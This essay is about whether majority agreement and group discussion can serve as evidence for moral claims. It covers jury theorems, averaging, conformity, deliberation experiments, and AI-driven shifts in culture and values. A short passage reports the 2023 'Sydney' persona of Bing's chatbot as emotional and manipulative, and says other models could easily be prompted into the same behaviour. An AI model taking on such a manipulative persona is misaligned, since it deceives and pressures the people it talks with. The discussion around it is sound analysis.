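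The main limitation for moral knowledge is that alignment is defined as a service people choose to reward. In 1840, for example, slaveholders would have restored the AI systems that kept their accounts. This kind of selection makes AI systems respond to what people approve of, even if people approve of something terrible.

### When AI changes what people approve of

AI systems may in turn affect what people approve of. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Firms and governments respond to people partly because they need human work, taxes and cooperation. As AI supplies more of these, firms and governments have less reason to respond. Forethought raises a similar doubt about liberal values, which may have spread because societies that hold them do better economically.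 That would give no reason to expect these values to last once human labour has no economic value.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) considers culture the most dangerous of the three because people notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but may not notice their own preferences changing. Sahoo defines memetic capture as AI systems gradually taking over how communities create, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and people can't tell. *Machine culture* likewise describes AI as changing how ideas arise, spread and get selected, since chatbots now teach people as well as recommend things to them. Sahoo is most concerned about AI companions, therapists and debating partners, because people work out their values in conversation.

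One of Sahoo's examples is "Sydney", an emotional and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney were bound to end up in training data, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave the same way. This suggests that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through what people publish. But Sydney does not meet Sahoo's own definition of memetic capture, because people noticed the persona at once and most disliked it.

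If people can't recognise capture, their contentment isn't evidence against it, which makes the theory hard to test. Sahoo proposes an index that would track how much of the culture people consume was made and chosen by other people, and how much they talk to each other rather than to AI. This would measure human influence, but not whether people's values were getting worse. If an AI system wrote a pamphlet that persuaded a country to stop keeping hens in cages, the index would fall even if the change were a moral improvement.

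People may also give up cultural influence because doing so benefits each of them individually. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model people who learn a skill by copying the best person they can find. Letting AI do most of the work halves both their error and the variation in their results. Only taking suggestions from AI reduces error by 20 per cent and variation by 5 per cent. Letting AI do most of the work gives better results straight away, so it spreads until everyone does it. But learners need variation to surpass their teachers, and in the simulations a population that only took suggestions overtook one that let AI do most of the work after 18 generations.

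In this model, competition between groups can protect the better practice if people learn mostly from their own group. But the percentages are assumptions, and the model is about skills, where people can see who is best. It is much harder to see who has the best moral views, so a society that lost its variety of moral views might never find out that it had lost anything useful.

### Futures that nobody chooses

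Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everybody became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen this.

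Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between states, or an advantage for defenders so great that each group can ignore its rivals. The people of the Andaman Islands had this last kind of protection until ships could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, anyone who doubts all three has to take it seriously. Suppose someone sees a 70 per cent chance that no world government will form, a 60 per cent chance that strong agreements will then be missing too, and a 50 per cent chance that, without either, defenders will have no great advantage. Extinction aside, that person should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 21 per cent or more.

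Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although this probably makes them poorer and less healthy. Assadi argues that such choices persist despite competition because people today are rich enough to afford them and technology changes too fast for selection to weed them out. If growth and invention eventually slow down, competitive pressure could return. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, competing digital minds might lose consciousness because it did not help them do their jobs.

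Advanced AI systems that never age and keep their goals unchanged might also enforce a society's decisions indefinitely. This would protect good values from competition, but it would also preserve mistakes, so a society that had done this in 1750 might still have slavery.

Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future leaves open whether such a future would be bad. Showing that it would be bad requires two further claims, that what wins differs from what is good and that the best possible futures are much better than merely decent ones. Many of the optimists about competition reject the first claim, at least for cooperation and kindness.

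Forethought accepts both claims, and lists obstacles to a very good future besides evolutionary forces. One is that some false ideas might be so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them and can never give them up. Another is that people may make the most important decisions early, before anyone has had time to work out what is right.

Selection could help as well. People who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so people with their values could come to control more of the world's wealth. But this favors patience more than goodness, so a patient fanatic would do just as well. Forethought also doubts that people would converge on the right view even without these obstacles, so ending competition would not be enough. It puts more hope in trade between people with different values. For example, those who wanted a fairly ordinary utopia could have the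 Milky Way, while a group with more unusual aims took the other galaxies. Such a deal would need to be enforced, and a locust would have no reason to agree to it.

### Whether a long reflection could end

Stopping competition could avert its dangers while humanity works out what is valuable, but Hanson thinks a pause that long would require a world government. Within a few decades, many people's small choices can together change a society in ways that are extremely hard to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, a government would have to control far more of life than it would to prevent a nuclear war.

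Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in a world where little happened except philosophical discussion might come to see that world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. Assadi worries more about competition than Hanson does, but also warns that a world government could become a global tyranny. Such a regime would have no foreign rivals to keep up with, and its subjects would have no better country to compare it with.

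Hanson's alternative relies on competition. He worries about "cultural drift", in which modern societies change their values quickly but so few cultures die out that harmful changes mostly persist. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a post on his blog, suggests that capitalism could select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. He opposes laws that would tie AI to human culture because they would stop more adaptive AI cultures from evolving.

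"Adaptive" here means able to last and grow, the standard earlier defenders of tradition used. The proposal therefore appeals only to people who expect to like what wins, or who think the alternative is collapse. Hanson expects to like it, and has said that a society of competing brain emulations would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does. Someone who values different things could accept all of Hanson's predictions and draw the opposite conclusion.

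Defenders of a long reflection have a good reply to part of Hanson's case. They could forbid only a few irreversible steps, such as releasing self-copying probes into space, and let technology and family life go on changing. If AI makes the reflection as quick as MacAskill hopes, the ban might have to last only a few years. But they would still have to decide which steps to forbid. Hanson would say that steps differ only in how hard they are to reverse, since almost any change short of extinction can be reversed if enough people cooperate.

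The risk that a period of reflection becomes permanent depends partly on its rules. If it ended after ten years unless a majority voted to renew it, no small group could keep it going. But a majority that had grown used to it, including people who had never lived in any other kind of society, might keep renewing it.

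## When a majority's moral judgment is evidence

A majority vote to extend a long reflection would settle what happened next, and it might also be evidence that extending it was right. A vote aggregates people's separate judgments, and under some conditions the result is far more reliable than any single judgment.

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The competence condition is that every voter has the same probability of picking the correct option, and that this probability is greater than one half. The independence condition is that, given the facts, one voter's error makes another's no more likely. If both conditions hold, larger groups are more likely to be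 right than smaller ones, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

For an odd number of voters, *N*, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where *i* runs from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*. Each term is the probability that exactly *i* voters are right, and the sum covers every value of *i* that makes a majority. With three voters and a competence of 0.55, the probability that all three are right is 0.166 and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.408, so the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage for larger groups.

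| Voters | Competence 0.55 | Competence 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 3 | 57 | 43 |
| 101 | 84 | 16 |
| 1,001 | over 99.9 | under 0.1 |

A group of three growing to five shows why extra voters help. The two newcomers can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. If they turn a wrong result into a right one, the final count is three right votes and two wrong ones. If they turn a right result into a wrong one, the count is two right and three wrong. Each can happen in three ways, so with a competence of 0.55 the newcomers are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, times as likely to correct the result as to spoil it. The same argument works for a group of any odd size. In a very large group, the law of large numbers means that the share of right votes will almost certainly be close to 55 per cent, which is a majority.

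With a competence of 0.45, all this works in reverse, and a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

### Many voters, one source

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because they may all have relied on the same evidence. Suppose everyone in a town gets their information from one newspaper, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Each reader independently has a 90 per cent chance of understanding it correctly, and otherwise votes the opposite way. A single voter is then right 66 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and a majority of three is right 69 per cent of the time. A very large electorate almost always votes in line with the newspaper, so it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Adding more voters can't raise that figure, because it makes up for readers' misunderstandings but not for the newspaper's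 mistakes.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) revised the theorem to allow for such common causes. Their example is a government that asks its economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists are likely to be wrong together even if they never talk to each other, because they all use the same misleading figures on the banks and the same mistaken theories.

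In the revised theorem, each question comes with its own evidence and circumstances, and votes are independent given these. Competence is then above one half on easy questions, where the evidence points most people the right way, and below one half on misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume only that competence is at least as likely to be a given amount above one half as the same amount below it. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but they don't become infallible. As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the share of questions that are easy, leaving aside questions on which voters do exactly as well as chance.

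For example, if each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right on 80 per cent of questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest, one voter is right 56 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 79 per cent of the time. Adding more voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80 per cent.

Large groups can be right less often than individuals if their members are more likely to be wrong than right on some questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of voters who are right 99 per cent of the time on half of all questions and 49 per cent of the time on the other half. One voter is right 74 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 10,001 voters is right only about 51 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly all the harder questions wrong.

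### Averages

Some judgments are numbers, and a group can combine those by averaging them. Three farmhands guess how many hens in a shed are lame. The true number is 20, and they guess 11, 20 and 35, so the average guess is 22. The social scientist Scott Page calls the rule that connects these numbers the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

The crowd error is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth, here 2² = 4. The farmhands' squared errors are 81, 0 and 225, which average 102. Diversity is the average squared distance between each guess and the average guess. Those squared distances are 121, 4 and 169, which average 98. The crowd error equals the average squared error minus the diversity, or 102 − 98 = 4.

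The theorem holds for any set of guesses, whether or not the people guessing are competent or independent. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the average guess plus the difference between the average guess and the truth. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel, because the differences between the guesses and their average add up to zero. Because the theorem assumes neither competence nor independence, it can't show that a crowd is close to the truth.

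The theorem also doesn't show that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate. If the third farmhand had guessed 65 instead of 35, diversity would have risen from 98 to 558, but the crowd error would also have risen, from 4 to 144. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises advocates of diversity for overlooking that ability and diversity play different roles in the formula. The theorem doesn't show that individuals should defer to the crowd either, and the online essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* also attacks that conclusion. The theorem compares the crowd with its average member, and in the original example the second farmhand was exactly right and would have done worse by adopting the crowd's average.

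Averaging moral judgments helps little when people are biased in the same direction. Suppose that a hen's pain matters 20 per cent as much as the same pain in a person, and that three people estimate 5, 8 and 11 per cent. Their average squared error is 150 and their diversity, the variance of their estimates, is only 6, so the squared error of the crowd's average is 144.

It is also unclear what to average, because moral importance, unlike the number of lame hens, has no natural unit. If one person thinks a hen's pain counts half as much as a human's and another thinks it counts a tenth as much, the average is 0.3. But if we ask them how many hens' pain would matter as much as one human's, they will say 2 and 10. The average is then 6, which makes a hen's pain count about 0.17 times as much as a human's.

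### Are voters competent on moral questions?

Jury theorems assume that a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this answer could be an objective fact, as moral realists hold, or something a society had already constructed. But on either view, it is hard to show that voters meet the theorems' conditions.

If moral realism is true, moral facts don't change with each election or at each border. If each of a legislature's 601 members independently had a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, and two such legislatures would almost never disagree. Yet some democracies have legalised euthanasia and same-sex marriage while others have refused, and majorities often change their minds. At least one of the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem must therefore fail.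 Differences in circumstances explain some of the disagreement, since a country deep in debt may be right not to spend what a richer one should. They explain less convincingly why countries that are otherwise much alike have opposite laws on euthanasia.

A conventionalist thinks the correct decision is the one that a community's prevailing norms recommend, and a majoritarian thinks it is the one most people approve of. Legislators can find out either fairly easily from opinion polls and advisers. But many of them vote according to their conscience, their party or their view of the national interest, so they aren't trying to answer the question they would be competent to answer. The theorem requires voters to be competent and to vote sincerely for the option they think correct by the relevant standard, and on these views we can't expect both. Like simple relativism, these views also leave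 little room to criticise a majority.

The argument against the realist defeats Condorcet's original theorem more clearly than the revised one. If different evidence misleads different countries, so that their legislatures' errors are unrelated, two legislatures that are each right 80 per cent of the time will disagree 32 per cent of the time. Frequent disagreement is therefore compatible with fairly reliable legislatures. But legislatures that are right only 20 per cent of the time would disagree just as often, so we still need a reason to think that voters do better than chance.

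Goodin and Spiekermann, in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, are more optimistic. They interpret competence and independence in ways that let jury theorems apply more widely, and they think that realism, conventionalism or majoritarianism would each provide a suitable standard of correctness. They argue that people who know nothing about an issue will vote at random and that a little information should make them slightly better than random, so they find it hard to see how people in general could do worse. But voters already have beliefs and biases before they receive information. A racist voter may be wrong about racial questions much more often than chance, and reading a racist newspaper won't make that voter more accurate.

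Dietrich (2008) gives the best reply on competence in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*. People who notice that they are wrong more often than right can reverse their judgments. A pundit who picks the wrong winner in 60 per cent of football matches would then be right 60 per cent of the time, so consistent incompetence shouldn't last.

Someone who is usually wrong about football results can learn this from the published scores and start reversing their predictions. Moral disputes aren't settled this way, so a voter who is usually wrong about them may never have a reason to reverse their judgments. Dietrich's argument also concerns competence across a wide range of questions. On a single question, Dietrich says, an observer usually can't tell whether the voters are competent, because the observer would need to know whether the evidence is misleading,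 and that is hard to know without knowing the answer.

### Working backwards from the result

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, suggest using the result of a vote to judge the voters' competence. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40 and voters are independent and equally competent, as the theorem assumes, each voter's probability of being right must be about 0.6 or about 0.4. Someone inclined to trust other people will usually find the higher figure more believable, and will be more confident in that choice after a vote of 70 to 30, because it is harder to believe that voters are right only 30 per cent of the time than 40 per cent.

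The majority's share of the vote matters when we don't know how competent the voters are. If we do know, only their competence and the majority's lead in votes affect how likely the majority is to be right, according to Condorcet's formula, which List (2002) examines in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. For example, if each voter has a 0.55 chance of being right and the options seemed equally likely beforehand, a vote of 10 to 0 and a vote of 505 to 495 both make the odds about 7 to 1 that the majority is right. In practice we don't know the voters' competence, and a result of 505 to 495 suggests that it is close to one half, in which case a lead of ten votes is very weak evidence.

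A large majority can also be a reason for suspicion. Goodin and Estlund imagine a 90 to 10 vote on a racially charged issue in an electorate that is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black. The voters may have been "100 percent accurate at tracking race" rather than 90 per cent accurate at finding the truth.

### A vote on slavery

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 400 are enslaved, and only the 600 free adults can vote on whether to keep slavery. They vote to keep it by 420 to 180. By Goodin and Estlund's reasoning, the voters' competence was about 70 per cent or about 30 per cent. We might favour the higher figure because we want to think well of the voters, but many of them own slaves, lend money to people who do, or buy cheap cotton. This makes the lower figure much easier to believe, even for someone who has not yet decided whether slavery is wrong.

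The shared interest lowers competence because it pushes most voters towards the same wrong answer. It also breaks independence. If one planter votes to keep slavery, the next probably will too, since their incomes come from the same source. We could restore independence by conditioning on the shared interest, as Dietrich and Spiekermann do with other common causes. But voters with that interest are right less than half the time, so a larger electorate would make a wrong majority more likely.

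If the 400 enslaved people also vote and 380 of them favor abolition, it wins by 560 to 440. They have an interest in the result too, but they know what it is like to be enslaved, which most of the other voters can only guess. Their bias is also opposite to that of the free voters, so the two can partly cancel out. For a constructivist who thinks a rule is correct only if everyone subject to it could accept it, a vote among the free leaves out the people whose answers matter most.

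Letting everyone vote doesn't always solve the problem, though. If only 50 of the 1,000 adults were enslaved and 70 per cent of the others voted as before, slavery would get at least 665 votes. Hens and people who are not yet born can't vote.

### Agreement that comes from conformity

Voters who have no interest in common may still copy each other. In *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Hill and Garner discuss people who express moral views partly to look good. The philosopher Neil Levy had defended this practice, partly by arguing that many people confidently holding a view is evidence for it. Hill and Garner doubt that these people's judgments are independent enough for their numbers to provide much evidence.

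Some people conform by hiding what they think. In an American survey that Hill and Garner cite, 26 per cent of liberals said openly that they wanted to restrict immigration, but the figure was 71 per cent when they were asked indirectly. In another, about 41 per cent of liberals and 14 per cent of conservatives hid their anger about affirmative action. Hill and Garner infer that liberals are more conformist. But liberals tend to disapprove of the hidden opinion on both topics, so conservatives might hide more on a topic where their own friends would disapprove. Either way, anonymity would reveal much of what people really thought, as with the Somali students' views on cutting.

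Secrecy helps less when people sincerely change their minds to fit in. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judging the lengths of lines were wrong 1 per cent of the time on their own, but 37 per cent of the time after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. A later review of such experiments found that people conformed about as much when the group would not learn their answers, which suggests that many of them came to doubt what they saw.

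Something similar happens with moral questions. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka questioned people in private, then in a group whose other members disagreed with them, then in private again. In the group, 80 per cent changed their views, and they did not change back afterwards. Some of this may have been persuasion, if the others gave good reasons. Whether discussion makes a group more accurate is a separate issue. But even people who sensibly defer to a group add little evidence of their own, so six people who agree may provide only as much evidence as one or two people judging independently.

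Levy replies that people rarely accept opinions without checking whether they are plausible. Hill and Garner agree, but point out that people check their opponents' claims much more carefully than their own side's. And if voters are only slightly competent, a little deference is enough to do harm. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe a model in which each voter follows an opinion leader with probability *r*, and otherwise judges correctly with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which has probability (1 − *r*)*p*. A huge electorate can overrule the leader's mistakes only if this is above one half. If *p* is 0.55, *r* has to be below about 9 per cent. If *r* is higher, millions of voters together are no more reliable than the leader.

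### What to check before counting heads

Before treating moral agreement as evidence, we should find out how many separate judgments it contains. In 1964, 98 per cent of the US senators who voted supported the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military action in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that each senator was 98 per cent likely to be right, or that each was only 2 per cent likely. The better explanation is that they all relied on President Johnson's fabrications. Party discipline has a similar effect. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends majority judgment on the assumption that people vote according to their own best judgment rather than with a faction. If 600 legislators belong to two parties and always vote as their leaders tell them, the result reflects about two judgments.

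Agreement is also better evidence when it extends to people who would lose if the majority got its way. A planter who votes for abolition gives up a fortune, so self-interest can't explain the vote. A majority for abolition among planters would therefore be much better evidence than the same majority among people who had never owned a slave or bought cotton. If possible, people should also give their views privately, before they learn what everyone else thinks.

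Finally, a majority's judgments may contradict each other. *When to Defer to Majority Testimony* (Pettit 2006) explains how this can happen even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three people are asked whether hens can suffer, whether it is wrong to farm animals that can suffer, and whether it is wrong to farm hens. Ann says yes to all three. Ben agrees that hens can suffer but thinks it is fine to farm animals that can. Carol thinks it would be wrong to farm such animals but denies that hens can suffer. A majority accepts each premise, but Ben and Carol, who are also a majority, reject the conclusion.

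Pettit shows that deferring only to large majorities reduces this danger. If 70 per cent of people accept each of two premises, at least 40 per cent accept both, so no more than 60 per cent can consistently reject the conclusion. Someone who defers only to majorities of 70 per cent or more will therefore accept both premises without having to reject the conclusion. With more issues, the threshold has to be higher.

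Pettit concludes that we should defer to a majority of equally intelligent and well-informed people on some beliefs but not others. A witness who is alone in remembering that a car went through a red light should probably accept that the light was green. But a person's belief that abortion is wrong is connected to many of their other beliefs, and if they reversed it just because most people disagreed, their new view would conflict with the rest. This is a good reason not to let a majority decide such a question for us, but the disagreement can still be a reason to be less confident and to ask the others why they think we are wrong.

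## When discussion beats pooling separate opinions

Jury theorems are about combining judgments that people have already made. They don't address whether people would judge better if they first asked each other for reasons. In *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion often leads groups to agree on something false, while markets in which people bet on events are good at collecting what individuals know. If that holds for moral questions, a long reflection would be a poor way to use the moral knowledge that people already have.

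### How discussion goes wrong

Discussion can start a cascade. Suppose the 51 members of a hospital committee say in turn whether a drug is safe, and each member's private evidence is right two thirds of the time. The first two say it is safe. The third has evidence that it isn't, but that is one piece against two, so she reasonably agrees with them. Everyone after her reasons the same way, and nobody learns what the other 49 knew. The first two speakers will both be wrong about 11 per cent of the time, while a majority of the committee voting separately would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

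People also keep quiet because they fear disapproval. Sunstein, in *Group Judgments*, cites the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which found that NASA staff had trouble getting dissenting opinions up through the agency's hierarchy.

Groups also neglect what only one member knows. Suppose three sisters are choosing a care home for their father. All three know the same two good things about the Elms, and each knows a different good thing about the Limes. Each sister on her own sees two reasons for the Elms and one for the Limes, but together they have three reasons for the Limes and two for the Elms. They will choose correctly only if they mention the facts that only one of them knows, and groups tend to dwell on what everyone already knows. This is a serious problem if discussion is meant to collect dispersed knowledge.

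A group that leans one way before a discussion often leans further that way afterwards, which psychologists call group polarisation. Sunstein reports that American appeals judges vote more ideologically when they sit only with judges appointed by presidents of the same party. Discussion also tends to make people more confident, even when it doesn't make them more accurate.

### Why nobody can bet on a moral claim

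In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Suppose a contract pays £1 if a new hospital opens on time, and it trades at 60p. A plumber who knows that the pipes haven't arrived can make money by selling it, which lowers the price. On a committee she might have kept quiet to avoid annoying her boss, but the market gives her a financial reason to reveal what she knows.

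No event would settle a prediction-market bet on whether it is wrong to keep hens in cages. Traders could bet on a substitute, such as whether most people will think it wrong in 2060, but they would profit by predicting opinion. A trader in 1750 who bet that most Britons would still accept slavery in 1760 would have won, even though slavery was wrong.

Markets could still help with the factual parts of a moral question. Robin Hanson has proposed that people vote on values and bet on beliefs. For example, voters would decide how much a hen's broken bones matter, and traders would estimate how many broken bones a ban on cages would prevent. Voters would still have to decide whether to discuss the moral question before voting.

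Sunstein argues that if discussion often fails on simple factual questions, it will probably fail on disputed questions of value too, because the same pressures apply. This is plausible, since people may fear disapproval of their moral views even more than of their factual ones. But the market that outperforms discussion on factual questions isn't available for moral ones. The realistic alternative is to pool separate opinions, and that can also fail badly. When Sunstein asked colleagues at the University of Chicago Law School to guess the weight of a space shuttle's fuel, the median answer was 200,000 pounds, while the correct answer is four million.

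### Twenty people who talked

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues compared discussion with pooling. They asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again privately.

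After twenty people had talked for a minute in four groups, the average of the groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers, given before any discussion. Pooled answers to questions that people had not discussed improved by less than 3 per cent on the second attempt, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the difference.

However, the advantage appeared only when the researchers pooled several groups; a single group did no better than the average of five separate people. Discussion made the answers within each group more alike, as Sunstein would expect, but it made the groups' answers differ more from each other. The groups' answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, so pooling them cancelled many of the remaining errors. People's revised private answers were more accurate still, especially when they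 came from different groups. The average of five people's revised answers, each from a different group, beat the average of the whole crowd's first answers.

Deliberating groups can reach an estimate by combining their members' first guesses or by working out a new number. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, studied 900 people in Argentina to compare these methods. To work out a new number for the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group might liken it to a building with 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each, which gives 350 metres, close to the true height of 324. The researchers told some groups of four to break problems into parts like this and others to share and combine their first guesses. The groups that broke problems into parts were modestly more accurate. In another experiment, breaking problems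 into parts helped people more when they did it together than when they did it alone.

A moral question about farming also has parts, such as how many hens are in pain, for how long, and how much their pain matters. Discussion could improve estimates of how many hens are in pain and for how long, just as it improved guesses about the tower. People can also discuss how much the pain matters, but no one can measure how far off their answers are.

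### When everyone can see that an argument works

A group of five may reason well together when a large crowd would not. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested larger groups, averaging 59 people, at science festivals in 11 French towns. Participants thought about a problem in silence for five minutes and then discussed it with their neighbours.

In one problem, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people first said they couldn't tell. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married then she is looking at John, and if she isn't then Paul is looking at her. The share of correct answers rose from 12 to 84 per cent during the discussion. On this and another logical problem, a majority gave the correct answer in two of 13 groups before discussion and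 in all 13 afterwards.

The results were less impressive for factual questions. Discussion improved the average answer in all six groups when people guessed how many lifts the Empire State Building has. For the number of goals scored in the 2010 World Cup, individuals became much more accurate but the groups' averages did not, because people with extreme guesses had moved towards the middle.

Mercier and Claidière also asked how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work. Because the question has no agreed answer, they drew no strong conclusions from the responses. Moral arguments occasionally work like the puzzle about Linda, as when someone points out that a man condemns his neighbour for something he does himself. More often, one person finds an argument compelling while another fully understands it but is unmoved.

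### Better voters, worse majorities

Discussion can make the majority less accurate even when it makes every voter more accurate. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had groups of five American students vote on whether political statements were true. Some groups could chat online for up to three minutes before each vote. The table gives the percentages of votes and majorities that were correct, with the statements sorted by how many people judged them correctly beforehand.

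| Statements | Votes, no chat | Votes, chat | Majorities, no chat | Majorities, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77 | 81 | 92 | 83 |
| Medium | 52 | 57 | 52 | 56 |
| Hard | 33 | 44 | 22 | 44 |

The arithmetic of voting explains the seemingly odd figures for easy statements. If five people vote separately and each is right 77 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 92 per cent of the time. After a chat, group members seem mostly to have voted the same way, so the majority was right about as often as a single member. The chat slightly improved members' judgment but removed most of the benefit of combining five votes.

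On hard statements, most people were wrong to begin with, so separate voting made things worse and voting together did less harm. It therefore helps to know whether most people start out right before deciding whether to hold a discussion, but with moral questions we usually don't. In that case, discussion reduces the risk of serious errors where people's first judgments are bad, but gives up some accuracy where they are good.

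Discussion also helps more when people don't all make the same mistakes. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this with AI models that forecast the answers to 202 questions about future events. Each model in a group of three made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasons for them, and revised its own. When three different models had the same background information, their error fell by about 4 per cent, roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 61.8 instead of 60.6 per cent. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. This is weak evidence that people learn more from those whose errors differ from their own, because only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, and it would not have been after correction for multiple comparisons.

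### Evidence that is easy to share

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2022) offers a model that explains why discussion sometimes helps and sometimes harms. Each piece of evidence, which may be a fact, an argument or an intuition, favours one of two options with a certain strength. People add up the evidence they have and vote for the option it favours. They can share evidence in a discussion, but they may fail to share some of it, and others may fail to absorb what is shared.

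Suppose three councillors are deciding whether to license a hen farm. Two have read the same leaflet, which counts as 1 point in favour. The third has read a vet's report, which counts as 3 points against. They vote two to one for the farm, although their combined evidence comes to 2 points against it. The vote counted the leaflet twice and gave no extra weight to the councillor with the strongest evidence. If she tells the others about the report, all three will vote against the farm.

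Voting can also miss evidence that matters only in combination. One councillor may know which feed the farm uses, and another may know that this feed makes hens' bones brittle. Neither fact will change a vote until somebody puts them together.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that no group can do better than a person who has all the evidence. If there are five pieces of evidence, each quite noisy, that person might be right 87 per cent of the time. A very large electorate approaches this limit without discussion if more than half the voters have all five pieces, which is a demanding condition. With discussion, it can approach the limit even if each voter starts with only a one in five chance of having any given piece, as long as people keep sharing and absorb 85 per cent of what they hear.

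In this model, discussion reliably reduces the problems of ignoring differences in how much voters know and missing evidence that matters only in combination. But it can make the double counting worse when people start with entirely separate evidence, when they are bad at sharing evidence but good at absorbing it, or when some evidence is much easier to share or absorb than the rest.

For example, suppose five nurses are deciding whether dying patients should generally get a blunt prognosis. Three have each had an experience that counts for 1 in favour. The fourth has had one that counts for 1.5 against, and the fifth one that counts for 1 against. The total is 0.5 in favour, so the right answer is yes, and the nurses reach it by three votes to two if they vote without talking. But suppose they talk first, and only the fourth nurse can put her experience into words. The others add it to their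 own, which leaves the first three at 0.5 against, and all five vote no, which is the wrong answer.

This case should most worry defenders of deliberation, because so much moral knowledge is hard to put into words that an articulate minority could talk everyone else out of what they know. But the nurses went wrong because they shared only part of their evidence. If all five had been able to explain themselves, they would have voted unanimously for the right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore recommend discussions in which people share a lot of evidence and no kind has an advantage, though they accept that some people may deserve more influence than others.

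### What happens when groups discuss moral questions

Researchers who study moral discussion can't measure accuracy, so they measure whether people agree and which way their opinions shift. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues asked 3,870 people in two countries to rate controversial actions, such as an abortion after 20 weeks, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a rating.

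Groups were more likely to agree if the person with the middle rating was confident and those on either side were less so. The person in the middle also had the most influence on the joint rating. When people rated again privately, the group's average had become more extreme in 41 per cent of the discussions and less extreme in 42.5 per cent, and the shifts away from the extremes were larger. So discussion doesn't always polarise people, even on questions like abortion.

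Deferring to the person in the middle can make a group more extreme. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10 and settle on 9, they move from an average of 6.3 to a position further from the centre. Deferring to the middle is also a doubtful way to find moral truth. In 1840, someone who wanted to free only the grandchildren of slaves would have been well placed to mediate between a planter and an abolitionist, despite being wrong about slavery.

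Other experiments use dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man in front of it. Psychologists call it utilitarian to accept such harm for the greater good. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) gave eight of these dilemmas to 73 people in 16 groups and found that the groups' joint judgments were more utilitarian than their members' own. But the discussion didn't change what people thought privately, so they had consented to verdicts they did not necessarily believe. They also felt less stressed after judging as a group, so sharing responsibility may have made the harm easier to accept.

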